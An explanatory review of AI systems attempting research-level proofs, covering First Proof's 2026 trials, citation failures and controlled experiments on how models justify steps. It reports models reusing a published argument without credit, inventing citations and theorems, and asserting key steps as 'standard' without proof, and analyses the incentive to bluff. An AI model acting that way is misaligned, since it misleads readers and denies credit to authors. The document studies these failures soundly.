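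In 2B, the UCLA harness gave a lightly disguised version of Schwartz's argument for the lower bound, keeping the four letters. Its bibliography lists the early papers by Michael Sadowsky and Walter Wunderlich but not Schwartz's. One of the referees, evidently Schwartz himself, wrote that given those citations "it is pretty shocking that mine is not" there. He had a personal interest in the matter, but both referees of 2A had made the same complaint about that proof.

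ChatGPT did cite Schwartz in 2C, but only as background to the second half, and it did not acknowledge that the first half follows him closely. It also wrongly credited Sadowsky with a smooth band. The curvature of Sadowsky's band can jump from point to point, and Halpern and Weaver built the first smooth one in 1977. The referees considered this error easy to fix and let it pass. The editors' table lists 2C only under incorrect citations, so it omits the more serious fault, the missing acknowledgment of Schwartz in the first half.

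Momus alone openly relied on Schwartz for the lower bound, in the failed submission 2D.

### Turetsky, Alon and Lentfer

The borrowing is harder to establish on problem 1, which comes from computability theory. The question is whether, if each symmetry of a structure can be defined effectively using some finite set of reference elements, one such set must work for all the symmetries. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński, who contributed the problem, took several days to build a counterexample from the rational numbers under addition, which shows that the answer is no. Turetsky had developed a technique for coding information into the symmetries of a structure, and one referee pointed out that an expert who knew the work of Turetsky and his co-authors well enough could have solved the problem in a few hours.

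Submissions 1B and 1C resemble each other and use arguments similar to those in this literature, but neither mentions Turetsky or the later papers that use his technique. Every referee who read either proof asked for minor revisions, chiefly because of the citations. One referee wrote that the omission is "a serious and very concerning oversight" if the system knew of Turetsky's work, and especially if that work directly inspired the proof. The referee thought this reasonably likely, partly because the problem shares keywords with the title of Turetsky's paper. Shared keywords are weaker evidence than a set of copied labels. The only faults in 1C were in its citations, and the referees found it the best explained of the four answers and perhaps slightly better explained than a typical human proof.

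In 3D, Momus proved the coin inequality for p = 1/k with the box argument of Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz, without citing them. The editors called this a direct replication. But the argument is only a few lines long, and a capable student might find it without having read the paper, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of where Momus got it. Momus also wrongly conjectured that the only other value of p for which the inequality holds is 0.

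The referees flagged citation problems in every answer to Problem 9, on counting formulas in algebra, including uncited "standard" results in 9A. In 9C, the proof of Lemma 3 clearly uses work by John Lentfer, one of the two mathematicians who set the problem, but ChatGPT did not credit him. It also presented Lemma 2 and its proof as if they were new, although both were already in print. Elsewhere in 9C, the right citations appear several sentences too early or too late, and one citation refers to a real theorem but gives the wrong place in the paper.

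A citation can also be missing because the system did not know of the work. The UCLA harness seems to have been unaware of a paper by Rhodes and Wilson that would have shortened its proof in 9B. ProofCouncil did not recognise the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture in 3A, so it also missed Pokrovskiy's partial result. Neither system borrowed from the work it failed to cite. The editors' table lists these cases under the same heading as 2A, so not all of the 15 proofs with a missing citation are cases of borrowing.

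Incorrect citations are a different problem, because they usually take the place of an argument. In 10D, Momus needed the definition of "proper proximality", the property that the problem asks about. It made up a plainly wrong definition and supported it with a paper written before anyone had defined the property for the algebras in the problem. The rest of its work was therefore unrelated to the problem. A reader could have caught the bad citation from the dates alone, but it took a specialist to find the false citations that hid gaps in 5C and 8A.

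### What the systems were asked to cite

Moskowitz reports that the organisers had prompted all the systems to include full citations. ChatGPT, however, was asked for complete proofs "or careful citations". This is a request for citations that support statements, so a system that proves every statement itself can meet it without naming anyone. The lower bound in 2B, for instance, comes with a full proof. Only the last line of the prompt, a request for a document that meets the "standards of rigor and scholarship" of the mathematical literature, bears on credit. A mathematician would understand from "scholarship" that borrowed ideas need a credit, but the prompt contains no explicit instruction to give one. The trial therefore can't show how the same models would respond to a direct instruction to name the source of every idea.

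The designers of the harnesses tried to improve on a single prompt. Scientific American explains that a basic model faced with an unsolved problem may invent a solution or a citation, and that companies and academics counter this by having other models check its work. The three systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro allow a rough comparison. ChatGPT had incorrect citations in six of its ten proofs, while ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness had them in two proofs each. Each of the three systems had missing citations in four proofs.

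One run per problem is too few to prove that the checking made the difference, but the result is what one would expect. A second model can look up a reference and compare it with the claim. When the reference is missing, the checking model has nothing to look up and must first identify that the argument comes from an existing source.

Web access is only a partial remedy. Gilbert recalls that people discussed an impression during the early runs that proofs were more likely to be correct when the models had no web access. She compares withholding access to telling a student to stay away from the library for a few weeks. If the impression is right, web access may help a model cite properly but make it less likely to find a correct proof.

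### Whether the models could have named their sources

The labels in 2A and 2B are the best evidence of copying in the trial, because the mathematics doesn't depend on them. Someone who found the inequality for λ independently would also get √3, since that is the answer, but would have no reason to choose the same four letters or use the term "T-pattern". The resemblance shows that these proofs depend on Schwartz's text, either directly or through another text that follows it.

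It does not show how the text reached the proof. The system may have opened the paper during the run, in which case it had the title and author but left them out. Or the base model may have learned the argument in training and reproduced it without any link to where it came from, in which case the system may have had no source to cite. First Proof published the systems' logs along with the proofs, so for some submissions it may be possible to find out which happened.

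In submission 2C, ChatGPT produced a reference to Schwartz's paper but gave him no credit for the lower bound, so ignorance of the paper can't explain the omission. ChatGPT shares its base model with ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation for 2A and 2B too, although a model that produces a reference in one run may fail to do so in another. In 9A, ProofCouncil listed the right papers in its bibliography but called their results standard and didn't connect the papers to the steps that used them.

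### Whether uncredited reuse by a model is plagiarism

Lauren Williams, one of the four editors, told Scientific American that many citations were missing and added, "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism." Moskowitz is blunter about the worst cases, writing that some correct answers followed published work so closely that they "would have been rejected for plagiarism". Both statements compare the proofs with what a person might have submitted, and neither accuses a model of plagiarism.

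The comparison is worded carefully because calling someone a plagiarist usually implies that they passed off another person's work as their own, and that they knew or should have known better. Nothing in the June trial shows that a language model intends to deceive anyone about where an argument came from, and the referees could not have determined this from the finished proofs, which were all they saw. If plagiarism requires intent, the word does not clearly apply to 2A.

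But the word "plagiarised" also describes texts. An editor who finds a published proof in a new manuscript, with the same labels and no citation, can reject the manuscript without deciding what the author intended. The harm to the earlier author does not depend on intent either, because readers of 2A would credit the wrong party with an idea that took Schwartz years to find. In this sense the first half of 2A is plagiarised. The case for calling 1B and 1C plagiarised is weaker because it rests on a referee's judgment of what was likely, and the word does not apply to 9B.

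Scholarly societies have held the people who submit papers responsible for a related fault, invented references. The Association for Computational Linguistics reversed its acceptance of papers that cited non-existent works, and stated that it made no difference whether a person or a model had written the references. Authors must confirm by hand that every source exists and is relevant. Although this rule covers only invented references, its reasoning also applies to missing ones, because an author who signs a model's proof vouches for where its ideas came from.

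Nobody had signed the proofs in June, which were only test material, so no one was claiming Schwartz's argument as their own. That changes when a company announces such proofs as its results, and by August OpenAI faced an allegation of research misconduct, as Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Williams hopes that mathematicians can press AI companies to make their products follow scientific ethics. Leaving the duty to cite to whoever signs the proof has a practical weakness, because someone could check every line of the lower bound in 2A, find each one correct, and still not learn that the argument was Schwartz's.

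## The October 2026 trial with separate marks for exposition and attribution

In June, referees could hardly lower a correct proof's grade for being hard to read or for using somebody's argument without credit. For its third batch, whose results appeared on 14 October 2026, First Proof had referees give each proof separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. A wrong answer could also score less than no answer.

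### Ten new problems and five systems

In August and September, mathematicians submitted unpublished problems in fields including geometry, topology, statistics and dynamics, each with a proof of at most 12 pages. First Proof chose ten after a first round of refereeing. Under the rules in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each system had one attempt at each problem. The editors ran the tests between 2 and 5 October, giving each system 24 hours and no human help. About 30 experts met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to mark the answers without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees marked each answer.

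Only ProofCouncil and OpenAI returned from June, and OpenAI entered GPT-6 Astra instead of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Anthropic supplied a harness called Siege, and an academic team entered one called MerLean. Humanize was the first entrant to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

| System | Models it calls | Web search | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 9 |
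| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, one call per problem | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 (5 declined) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. On two of the problems, every system except Humanize received full marks for correctness. On two others, only ProofCouncil passed. Every answer from Humanize contained major errors, and the reviewers judged the system generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

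First Proof received unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had systems in the trial. The anonymous marking gives some protection against favouritism, and First Proof published the proofs, referee reports and logs for others to inspect.

### Why a wrong proof could score below a blank page

Referees marked correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and First Proof counted an answer as correct if its average was at least 0.5. This threshold allows minor errors that a reader can easily fix. An answer can also pass when referees disagree, for example if one of two referees gives it 1 and the other gives it 0.

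A blank answer scored 0, as did a partial result that the system acknowledged as partial, but a wrong proof could score below 0. First Proof wanted systems to return no answer instead of an incorrect one. *From Solvers to Research* adds that this scoring rule makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. That burden had been heavy for submission 8A in June.

To see how the rule changes the incentive to bluff, suppose that a system has worked out everything except the key step. It can leave the page blank, admit that the step is missing, or write that the step follows "by standard arguments" and submit the result as a complete proof. Say that the bluff has a 30 per cent chance of passing with a mark of 1. If a failed proof scores 0, the bluff is worth 0.3 on average, more than either honest choice. If a failed proof scores −1, the bluff is worth

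0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4,

and both honest choices, at 0, are better.

More generally, let q be the chance that the proof passes with full marks, and let −w be the mark if it fails. The expected mark from submitting is positive when q − (1 − q)w > 0, that is, when q > w/(1 + w). If a failed proof gets −1, q must be above 1/2; if it gets −0.5, q must be above 1/3. Here q is the chance that the referees accept the proof, which can differ from the chance that the missing step is true. The invented theorem in June's 4C was true, but the proof still failed, and a proof with a false step would pass if nobody noticed the error. Negative marks therefore discourage bluffing only to the extent that referees can detect it.

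They also affect only the average mark. Most readers will remember the number of correct answers, which treats a false proof, an honest partial result and a blank page the same. Siege declined problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10 and scored 0 on each. If it had submitted five worthless proofs instead, at −1 each, it would have lost five points but still had three correct answers. A developer who cares mainly about the number of correct answers therefore still has a reason to submit something for each problem.

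Siege's caution also did not give it a higher success rate on the problems it attempted. Three of its five submissions were correct, compared with seven of ten for Astra, although these numbers are too small to rank the two for reliability. ProofCouncil solved four of the five problems that Siege declined. Siege's caution did benefit the referees, who were spared up to five bad proofs.

### Correct proofs with poor exposition or citations

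The referees judged that 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's had adequate citations. Astra had 7 correct proofs, so at least 3 of them had inadequate citations. ProofCouncil had 9 correct proofs, so at least 2 of them had inadequate citations. The true numbers are higher if any of the adequately cited proofs were wrong.

Exposition was weak across the field. ProofCouncil received full marks for it on four submissions, according to *From Solvers to Research*, but First Proof reports that a third of ProofCouncil's responses had a negative average. That is about three of the ten, which leaves about three in between. Only one of ProofCouncil's answers fell short on correctness, so at least two correct proofs had exposition that the referees on average marked below zero. The system can evidently explain an argument well, but it does not do so reliably.

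June's grades would not have shown these cases. In October, a proof that was correct but hard to follow, like June's 6B, could get full marks for correctness and a negative mark for exposition.

An exposition mark is a single number, and a referee might give a low one because the proof glosses over the key step, never defines a term, or buries the idea under pages of routine algebra. First Proof's announcement calls exposition "generally weak" without separating these faults, and it does not repeat June's observation that the systems glossed over the hardest steps. The scores therefore don't show whether the key step was again the part the models explained worst.

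The correctness marks give some indirect evidence about the most damaging cases. If a key step is missing and a specialist would need a substantial new argument to supply it, the fault is more than a minor error and the proof should score below 0.5. ProofCouncil scored above 0.5 on nine problems. Unless the referees overlooked something, those nine proofs either argued the key step or left only a gap that a specialist could easily fill. Glossed key steps had caused several proofs to fail in June, so the best system seems to have had less of this trouble in October. A milder glossed step, which an expert can complete but a newcomer cannot, would mainly affect the exposition mark, where ProofCouncil did much worse.

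### What a harness added to the model

ProofCouncil uses Astra as its base model, so comparing the two entries is close to comparing a model alone with a harness built on it. The harness had two more correct answers and three more with adequate citations. It cost $1,888 for the ten problems, or about $189 each, while Astra alone cost $36, or $3.60 each. The difference in cost works out to $926 per additional correct answer.

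The gain of two is a net figure. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the marks problem by problem. The ProofCouncil harness passed three problems that the Astra model failed, labelled flow entropy, Tyurin mirrors and Darcy minimax. But it fell short on a fourth, geodesic boundaries, where a single call to Astra had earned an average of 0.67.

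MerLean gives a stronger reason not to assume that harnesses help in general. It also calls Astra, along with GPT-6.1 Sol, and also had web search, but it solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. Humanize cost about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil, and solved nothing. Calling models many times evidently does not help by itself. The results don't show whether Siege helped, because First Proof did not test Claude Opus 5.5 without it.

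Even the gap between ProofCouncil and Astra has more than one possible cause. ProofCouncil also calls Astra Pro, two Claude models and a Gemini model, any of which might have supplied an idea or caught an error. It also used far more computation. For the price of one ProofCouncil run, Astra could have attempted the whole set 52 times, and some of those attempts might have solved the problems it missed. A person or program would still have had to pick out the good proofs, which is a large part of a harness's job. First Proof did not compare ProofCouncil with repeated Astra attempts at equal cost, and *From Solvers to Research* concludes that the reported costs do not isolate the effect of the harness.

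Jiang and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a harness matter by taking their own apart. In their system, Ansatz, several workers propose arguments, and a separate verifier accepts or rejects each intermediate claim. A curator keeps a map of plans, obstacles and dead ends, and a main agent assigns the work and can ask for advice on strategy. In September they ran it without web access on First Proof's June problems. Its own verifier accepted solutions to eight problems within a time limit, and to a ninth, Guth's problem about boxes, after they extended the run and made the main agent ask for advice on strategy. The system found only a partial answer to the weighted-coins problem.

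They then ran versions with one part missing or replaced. The system still solved eight problems with a plain notebook in place of the structured record of accepted claims. It solved seven without the curator and its map, six without advice on strategy, and six when the workers checked their own claims. These versions also had five workers instead of ten and a different rule for when to stop, so the lower scores can't be attributed entirely to the missing or replaced part.

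The self-checking test gives the clearest reason to think a separate checker might help. Workers who reviewed their own claims rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier later examined 206 of the claims they had accepted and rejected 20, after which one of the seven problems this version had apparently solved no longer counted as solved. The 206 were not a random sample, so the true rate of bad claims could be higher or lower. The fresh verifier was also a language model and could have been wrong. Still, the workers had approved nearly all their own claims, and a proof from a single prompt gets no outside check before a referee reads it.

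On the October problems, Ansatz used Astra for its workers and its verifier, again without web access. Its verifier accepted complete solutions to nine problems, the same nine that ProofCouncil solved. Geodesic boundaries took the most effort and remained unsolved after a run of about nine hours and about 83 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Ansatz and ProofCouncil, both elaborate harnesses, missed this problem, while Astra passed it in one call. Each entry in the trial had only one run, so luck may fully explain the difference.

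No expert has graded Ansatz's October proofs. A second language model compared the recorded statements with the published answers, but did not review the proofs. The result supports the view that extra search and checking around Astra can solve more problems, but it is not evidence about exposition or attribution. The evidence on those comes from the referees' marks for ProofCouncil, which suggest that the spending improved citations but that about a third of the answers were still poorly written.

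Price affects who can use these systems. First Proof warns that access to computing resources may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. A department could easily let every student put ten problems to Astra for $36, but few could do the same at ProofCouncil's price. Both have become cheaper since June, when ProofCouncil cost about $3,200 and OpenAI's model cost $117. But the model's price fell faster, so ProofCouncil went from about 27 times as expensive to about 52 times.

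### Comparing October with June

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. For OpenAI's model, this matches the editors' earlier decisions: they passed five of its answers in June, and it had seven correct in October. ProofCouncil had nine correct in October, which implies seven in June, but the editors had passed only six, so its improvement could be two or three.

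Citations also improved, and First Proof calls the improvement substantial. In June the referees found no fault with the citations in two of ChatGPT's ten proofs and three of ProofCouncil's nine. In October the figures were four and seven, but some of the rise may come from the change of measure, since a proof with *adequate* citations may still contain a small citation mistake that a June referee would have flagged.

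The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size, because almost everything about the trial changed between June and October. The problems were new, and the human proofs could run to 12 pages instead of eight. In June the editors decided the grades, whereas in October a pass depended on the referees' average. An openly incomplete answer such as 4A was rejected in June along with the false proofs, but under the October rules it would have scored 0 and ranked above them. OpenAI entered a different model, ProofCouncil used a new set of models, and the other three systems had not taken part before.

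OpenAI's models solved 12 of the 20 problems across the two batches, but no single model did so, and the 20 answers were not judged by the same test. *From Solvers to Research* therefore advises against pooling the batches. Distinguishing the effect of better models from that of easier problems would require both generations of a system to attempt the same unseen problems, with the same referees marking the answers. First Proof plans a fourth batch for the first half of January 2027, in which it will test open-weight and frontier systems separately.

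## Controlled experiments on how models justify and cite

First Proof's referees did not compare model proofs directly with human ones. In an experiment, researchers can give a model a theorem with a known human proof, restrict what it may cite, change one instruction, or delete a step and ask the model to fill it in. These experiments usually use mathematics that is easier or older than current research, and another model often grades the answers.

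### Euclid's *Elements* proved again

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues had three models write new proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The book suits this test because each proof may use only earlier propositions and a fixed set of foundations. These are 132 definitions, five postulates (such as that a straight line can join any two points) and five common notions (such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other). A structured edition of Thomas Heath's English translation lists what each of Euclid's proofs relies on, so the models' proofs can be compared with Euclid's.

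For each proposition, a model received the statement and the permitted sources but not Euclid's proof. It had to write a step-by-step proof and list everything it used. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

Li and colleagues compared the lists by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items on both lists divided by the number of items on at least one:

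J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

J is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Suppose a human proof cites Propositions 1.4, 1.5 and 1.16, while a model cites 1.4, 1.5, Postulate 1, Common Notion 1 and Definition 1.15. The proofs share two of the six distinct items cited, so J = 2/6, or about 0.33. If a second run of the model cites Common Notion 3 instead of Definition 1.15 but is otherwise the same, the two model proofs share four of six items, and J is about 0.67.

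The real averages are close to these invented ones. Opus scored about 0.37 against Heath's text and about 0.68 against its own other runs. The models also wrote longer proofs and cited foundations much more often:

| Source of proofs | Average words per proof | Citations in all | Share citing definitions, postulates or common notions | Proofs by a different route from Euclid's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
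| Heath's Euclid | 314 | 1,889 | 13% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (average of three runs) | 568 | about 3,575 | about 40% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | over 4,900 | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | over 4,900 | 48% | 35% |

Opus cited nearly six times as many foundations as Heath's text, but it also cited slightly more earlier propositions, so the foundations did not replace them. Dividing the totals by 465 gives about 3.1 foundations and 4.6 propositions per proof for Opus, compared with about 0.5 and 3.5 for Heath's text.

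The theorems that Opus cited also tended to come from earlier in the book. Where it took a different route from Euclid's, on average 47 per cent of the items that only Opus cited were results or foundations on which Euclid's citations depend. Where Euclid cites an established result, the model often starts again from the material behind it, a style that Li and colleagues call "building from the ground up".

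### Proposition 18 of Book V

In one case, Proposition 5.18, the two lists have no items in common. The proposition is about ratios of magnitudes such as lengths. In modern notation, if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. With fractions, we could prove this by adding 1 to both sides, but Euclid did not treat ratios as numbers.

Euclid's proof is by contradiction and cites three earlier theorems. Write s for c + d, and suppose that (a + b) : b is not equal to s : d. Then it equals s : x for some magnitude x other than d. Proposition 5.17 is the converse of 5.18 and lets us subtract the second term of each ratio from the first, so a : b = (s − x) : x. Since a : b also equals c : d, Proposition 5.11 gives (s − x) : x = c : d. If x is less than d, then s − x is greater than c. Proposition 5.14 then implies that x is greater than d, a contradiction. The case where x is greater than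 d leads to a contradiction in the same way.

The model instead went back to Definition 5.5, under which the ratios a : b and c : d are equal if, for all positive whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is greater than, equal to or less than nd. To prove the result directly from this definition, we have to compare m(a + b) with nb. If n is at most m, then m(a + b) is greater, because mb is at least nb, and m(c + d) is greater than nd for the same reason. If n is greater than m, subtracting mb from both sides leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b. By hypothesis, mc compares with (n − m)d in the same way, and adding md to both sides gives the comparison of m(c + d) with nd.

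Both arguments reach the result, and neither has a glossed step. The direct argument is arguably more rigorous, because Euclid's proof assumes that the magnitude x exists, which he has not yet shown. But the direct argument obscures the close connection between 5.18 and 5.17, which is plain in Euclid's proof.

### Limits of the comparison with Euclid

The two Jaccard averages exaggerate how much the arguments differ. A model proof that cites all four of Heath's sources plus four others scores only 0.5, although it omits none of his. Two runs of Opus cite similar numbers of items, so this limit hardly affects their score. The 0.68 figure also measures how consistently one model repeats itself, but Li and colleagues report that different models also generally resemble each other more than they resemble Heath's text.

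The models had to list everything they used, whereas Heath's text often leaves definitions and common notions implicit. This may explain part of the difference in citing foundations.

With only one human baseline, we also can't tell how similar two human authors would be. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) used a wider sample of human solutions to competition problems. They grouped solutions by technique and found that, on average, 24 per cent of a model's correct solutions fell outside every human group. Models often used obscure theorems in number theory and heavy calculation in geometry. The collection of human solutions was incomplete, so some of these methods may be less unusual than they look.

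A model judge also did most of the sorting in the Euclid study, and two of the paper's authors checked part of it. They reviewed all 29 errors the judge had flagged in the Opus runs and overturned three. They also agreed with the judge on a sample of 18 of the 371 proofs it had labelled as taking a different route, but called four borderline. They did not sample the largest group, about two-thirds of the Opus proofs, which the judge had labelled as following Euclid's argument in finer or coarser detail.

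The study supports one half of the referees' complaint, that models spell out basics a mathematician would leave unstated. It provides little evidence about glossed steps, because the models could prove nearly everything. Opus made 26 confirmed errors in 1,395 proofs, and the judge found none by the other two models. The study can't measure missing credit, because every permitted source is an item in the same ancient book and citations serve only to support steps. A model that took its idea from a later commentary on Euclid would have had no way to cite it.

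### Asking for a different style

Li and colleagues also tested whether instructions could change the habit. They told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems and ran it on all 465 propositions again. The instruction moved the average by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.047). Giving the model a separate table of theorem statements from earlier books had a larger effect (d of about 0.2), but 42 to 48 per cent of its citations were still to foundations. Difficulty in looking up theorems may therefore explain only a small part of the habit.

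The length of a proof is much easier to change, as Petrov and colleagues found with 382 competition problems. To measure padding, they had a strong model shorten each correct proof as far as possible without changing its logic. Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. When the researchers asked for brevity, the models wrote more concisely, but the share of problems with a correct and complete solution fell by a median of 5.5 percentage points under a mild instruction and 10.9 under a strong one. The worst-affected model lost 31.7 points.

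Petrov and colleagues attribute this loss to models skipping critical steps or asserting them without proof. Someone shortening a proof for an expert would cut the routine steps first, and the padded proofs had plenty of those, yet the instruction led models to gloss over critical ones. An automatic judge decided which solutions were complete, so some of the loss may come from it rejecting short proofs that a trained reader would have accepted.

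Models also cite sources when asked. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. Because of the attribution failures in First Proof's June trial, they explicitly asked the models to cite any outside results they used. On the first attempt, with web access, GPT-5.6 Sol cited an average of 3.3 outside sources or named results (median 2). In 93 per cent of its responses, it also cited the paper that had posed the conjecture.

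Two stronger models then tried the unsolved conjectures without web access. Their median was also two citations, but about 60 per cent of these were named theorems or results, and the rest were constructions, formulas and the like. In the first attempt, more than half the citations had been to preprints, journal articles or other papers. The lack of web access may not fully explain the change, because the new prompt also told the models not to discuss whether the conjecture was already settled, which could easily have led them to name fewer papers.

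Asking for citations also had a drawback. In the first attempt, the median response made 18 web searches, and Jenne and colleagues thought the model was often reviewing the literature instead of working on the problem, so they removed web access. They counted citations without checking whether the responses credited the works whose ideas they used, so we still don't know whether a direct request would have got Schwartz credited in June's submission 2A.

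### Removing a step and asking for it back

A masked-step test measures whether a model can supply a key step when it has to try. In *Mask-Proof*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took proofs from research papers dated August to October 2025 and hid one formula at a time. A program chose steps that a model could not restore from nearby text alone, and mathematicians checked all 292 resulting problems. Another model judged whether each answer was equivalent to the hidden formula, and agreed with experts on 96.8 per cent of a sample of 1,273 answers.

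The best of the 17 models, GPT-5.2, restored 63.3 per cent of the steps, and the weakest, Qwen3-14B, restored 8.1 per cent. Scores rose sharply when Zhang and colleagues hid random steps instead of selected ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 29.0 to 74.4 per cent. A version of the same model that reasons at length before answering scored 49.2 per cent on the selected steps, well ahead of the standard version, but only matched it on random steps, at 74.0 per cent. Most lines of a research proof seem easy enough for the weaker version to fill in, so a proof can look strong in most lines and still fail at a crucial step.

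Among the selected steps, models had the most trouble with structural transformations and with applying a lemma or theorem. Three strong models averaged 36 and 37 per cent on these two types. They restored 58 per cent of the hidden steps in direct proofs but only 24 per cent in proofs by case analysis. In one algebra problem, a DeepSeek model gave a wrong answer that looked almost right, a pair of matrices with two signs reversed, which produces the polynomial f(x, −y) instead of f(x, y).

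Restoring a step is also easier than finding it. One masked competition proof concerns S(n), the sum of the k-th powers of the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle. The hidden line relates S(n) to the same sum for a much smaller row:

S(n) ≡ p · S((n + 1)/p − 1) (mod pᵉ).

The next words of the proof explain that this comes from grouping the terms into blocks of length p and then using induction, so the model only has to write the formula. On a set of 30 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro restored 58.6 per cent of the hidden steps but earned only 17.6 per cent of the points when it had to write whole proofs. To check whether the later text gives away the hidden steps, Zhang and colleagues cut most of the text after the gap. Two small models lost less than four points each, so the later text is probably not the main source of the scores.

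The program picked these steps because they were hard to guess, which partly explains the lower scores on them. The test also measures whether a model *can* supply a key step, not whether it would write that step out in its own proof.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes another kind of mask that hides dozens of small items in a formal logic proof, such as rule names and intermediate conclusions. A model has to fill in all of them so that they fit together, but it need not recover the original proof. This tests consistency across a whole proof more than the ability to supply one difficult idea.

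### Eight proofs with an unjustified premise

In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (June 2026), Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined what takes the place of a missing argument. They audited eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model that was already old by then. The proofs answered three questions from First Proof's first batch, which dates from February. None was both correct and complete.

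The audit confirmed no invented citations, but every proof contained at least one unjustified claim that the rest of the argument depended on. One question concerns a probability measure from quantum field theory on random fields in three dimensions. It asks whether shifting every field by a fixed smooth function changes which events have probability zero. It does, but one Flash proof concluded the opposite. The proof asserted that the measure is equivalent to a simpler Gaussian one and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", with no proof or reference. The assertion is false, though the rest of the proof follows correctly from it.

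The eight-out-of-eight result is less striking than it sounds, because five of the proofs reached a false conclusion and so had to contain an invalid step. The auditors had also chosen the three questions because earlier answers to them had shown unsupported claims or invented references, and only one person read the proofs. The audit is more useful for showing how the proofs presented their faulty steps.

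It also tested a simple detector. A program searched the proofs for phrases such as "standard argument" and "well-known", and a model then classified each flagged sentence by whether it made an unsupported claim that the proof depended on. The model classified five sentences as such claims, and the human reader agreed on all five, a precision of 100 per cent. A detector that was right only 55 per cent of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 tries. A sixth flagged sentence, about an elementary fact, could have produced a false alarm, but the model crashed before classifying it.

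The five sentences came from four of the eight proofs, so recall was 50 per cent. The faults in the other four had no telltale phrase. One proof used a real formula for an integral but ignored the extra twist that was the whole point of the question. The detector would probably have missed June's submission 5C for the same reason. The result cited there held from *almost* every starting state.

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a similar result with stronger models. Their harness requires the model to tag each key step and argue it in full detail. When they removed this requirement on two research problems in probability, the model worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the harder upper bound. They also gave each problem to GPT-5.5 Pro five times with a single prompt, and all ten answers omitted essential steps. The test used only two problems, both chosen because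 the full harness had solved them, so it shows that the pattern occurs but doesn't measure how common it is.

The record on First Proof's February questions is more mixed than Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest when they describe the strongest public models as "consistently wrong." In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues reported only that the best public systems "struggle to answer many of our questions" in one attempt. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI estimated that at least five of its model's ten proofs were probably correct, including its answer to question 5, on which Flash failed three times. OpenAI initially believed its answer to question 2 was right, but later changed its mind. According to Scientific American, the companies' internal systems did far better than their public ones. Abouzaid and colleagues confirmed in June that First Proof never formally graded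 the February batch. ProofCouncil gave nine correct answers in October, so Flash's failures are a poor guide to what current systems can prove.

### Conflicting findings on invented references

The experimenters and the referees broadly agree that models give too much routine detail and sometimes assert a key step without an argument. They seem to disagree about references. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee confirmed no invented citations among the 22 in their eight proofs. An and colleagues found faults in "a high percentage" of the citations by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 when their harness did not check them, but gave no figure. First Proof's referees had also found false citations in June.

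Much of this conflict comes from what each group counted. An and colleagues counted wrong attributions, dead links and real sources that do not contain the stated result. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's program only looked for a paper with a similar title or an author with the same surname. It matched a number theory work to a paper on gravitational waves because of a shared surname. It would also have accepted June's submission 4C, since Guth's paper exists and only the theorem was invented.

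The program matched 16 of the 22 citations. If the six unresolved ones were all invented, the rate would be 27 per cent. One of the six refers to lecture notes from 2009 that the auditors could not find. Some of the matched citations also had errors, such as a bibliography entry that gives the topologist D. C. Ravenel the initials J. H. A fair number of the citations may therefore be bad, and the audit is too small to show whether Flash invents fewer than stronger models do.

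Human graders for *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, also found that models cited plausible-sounding but invented papers when attempting a discrete mathematics problem for which they had no textbook method. Gemini 3.0 Pro did find the correct paper and summarised it plausibly, but did not explain its core idea in detail. The grader gave the answer half marks because the problem was so hard, but said it should not count as a proof.

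## Proofs released by AI companies and what outside readers found

When an AI company releases proofs, it decides which ones the public sees. In the trials and experiments, people outside the companies mostly chose the problems and saw the failures as well as the successes. Mathematicians who read the released proofs know they came from an AI company, and sometimes find their own work in them.

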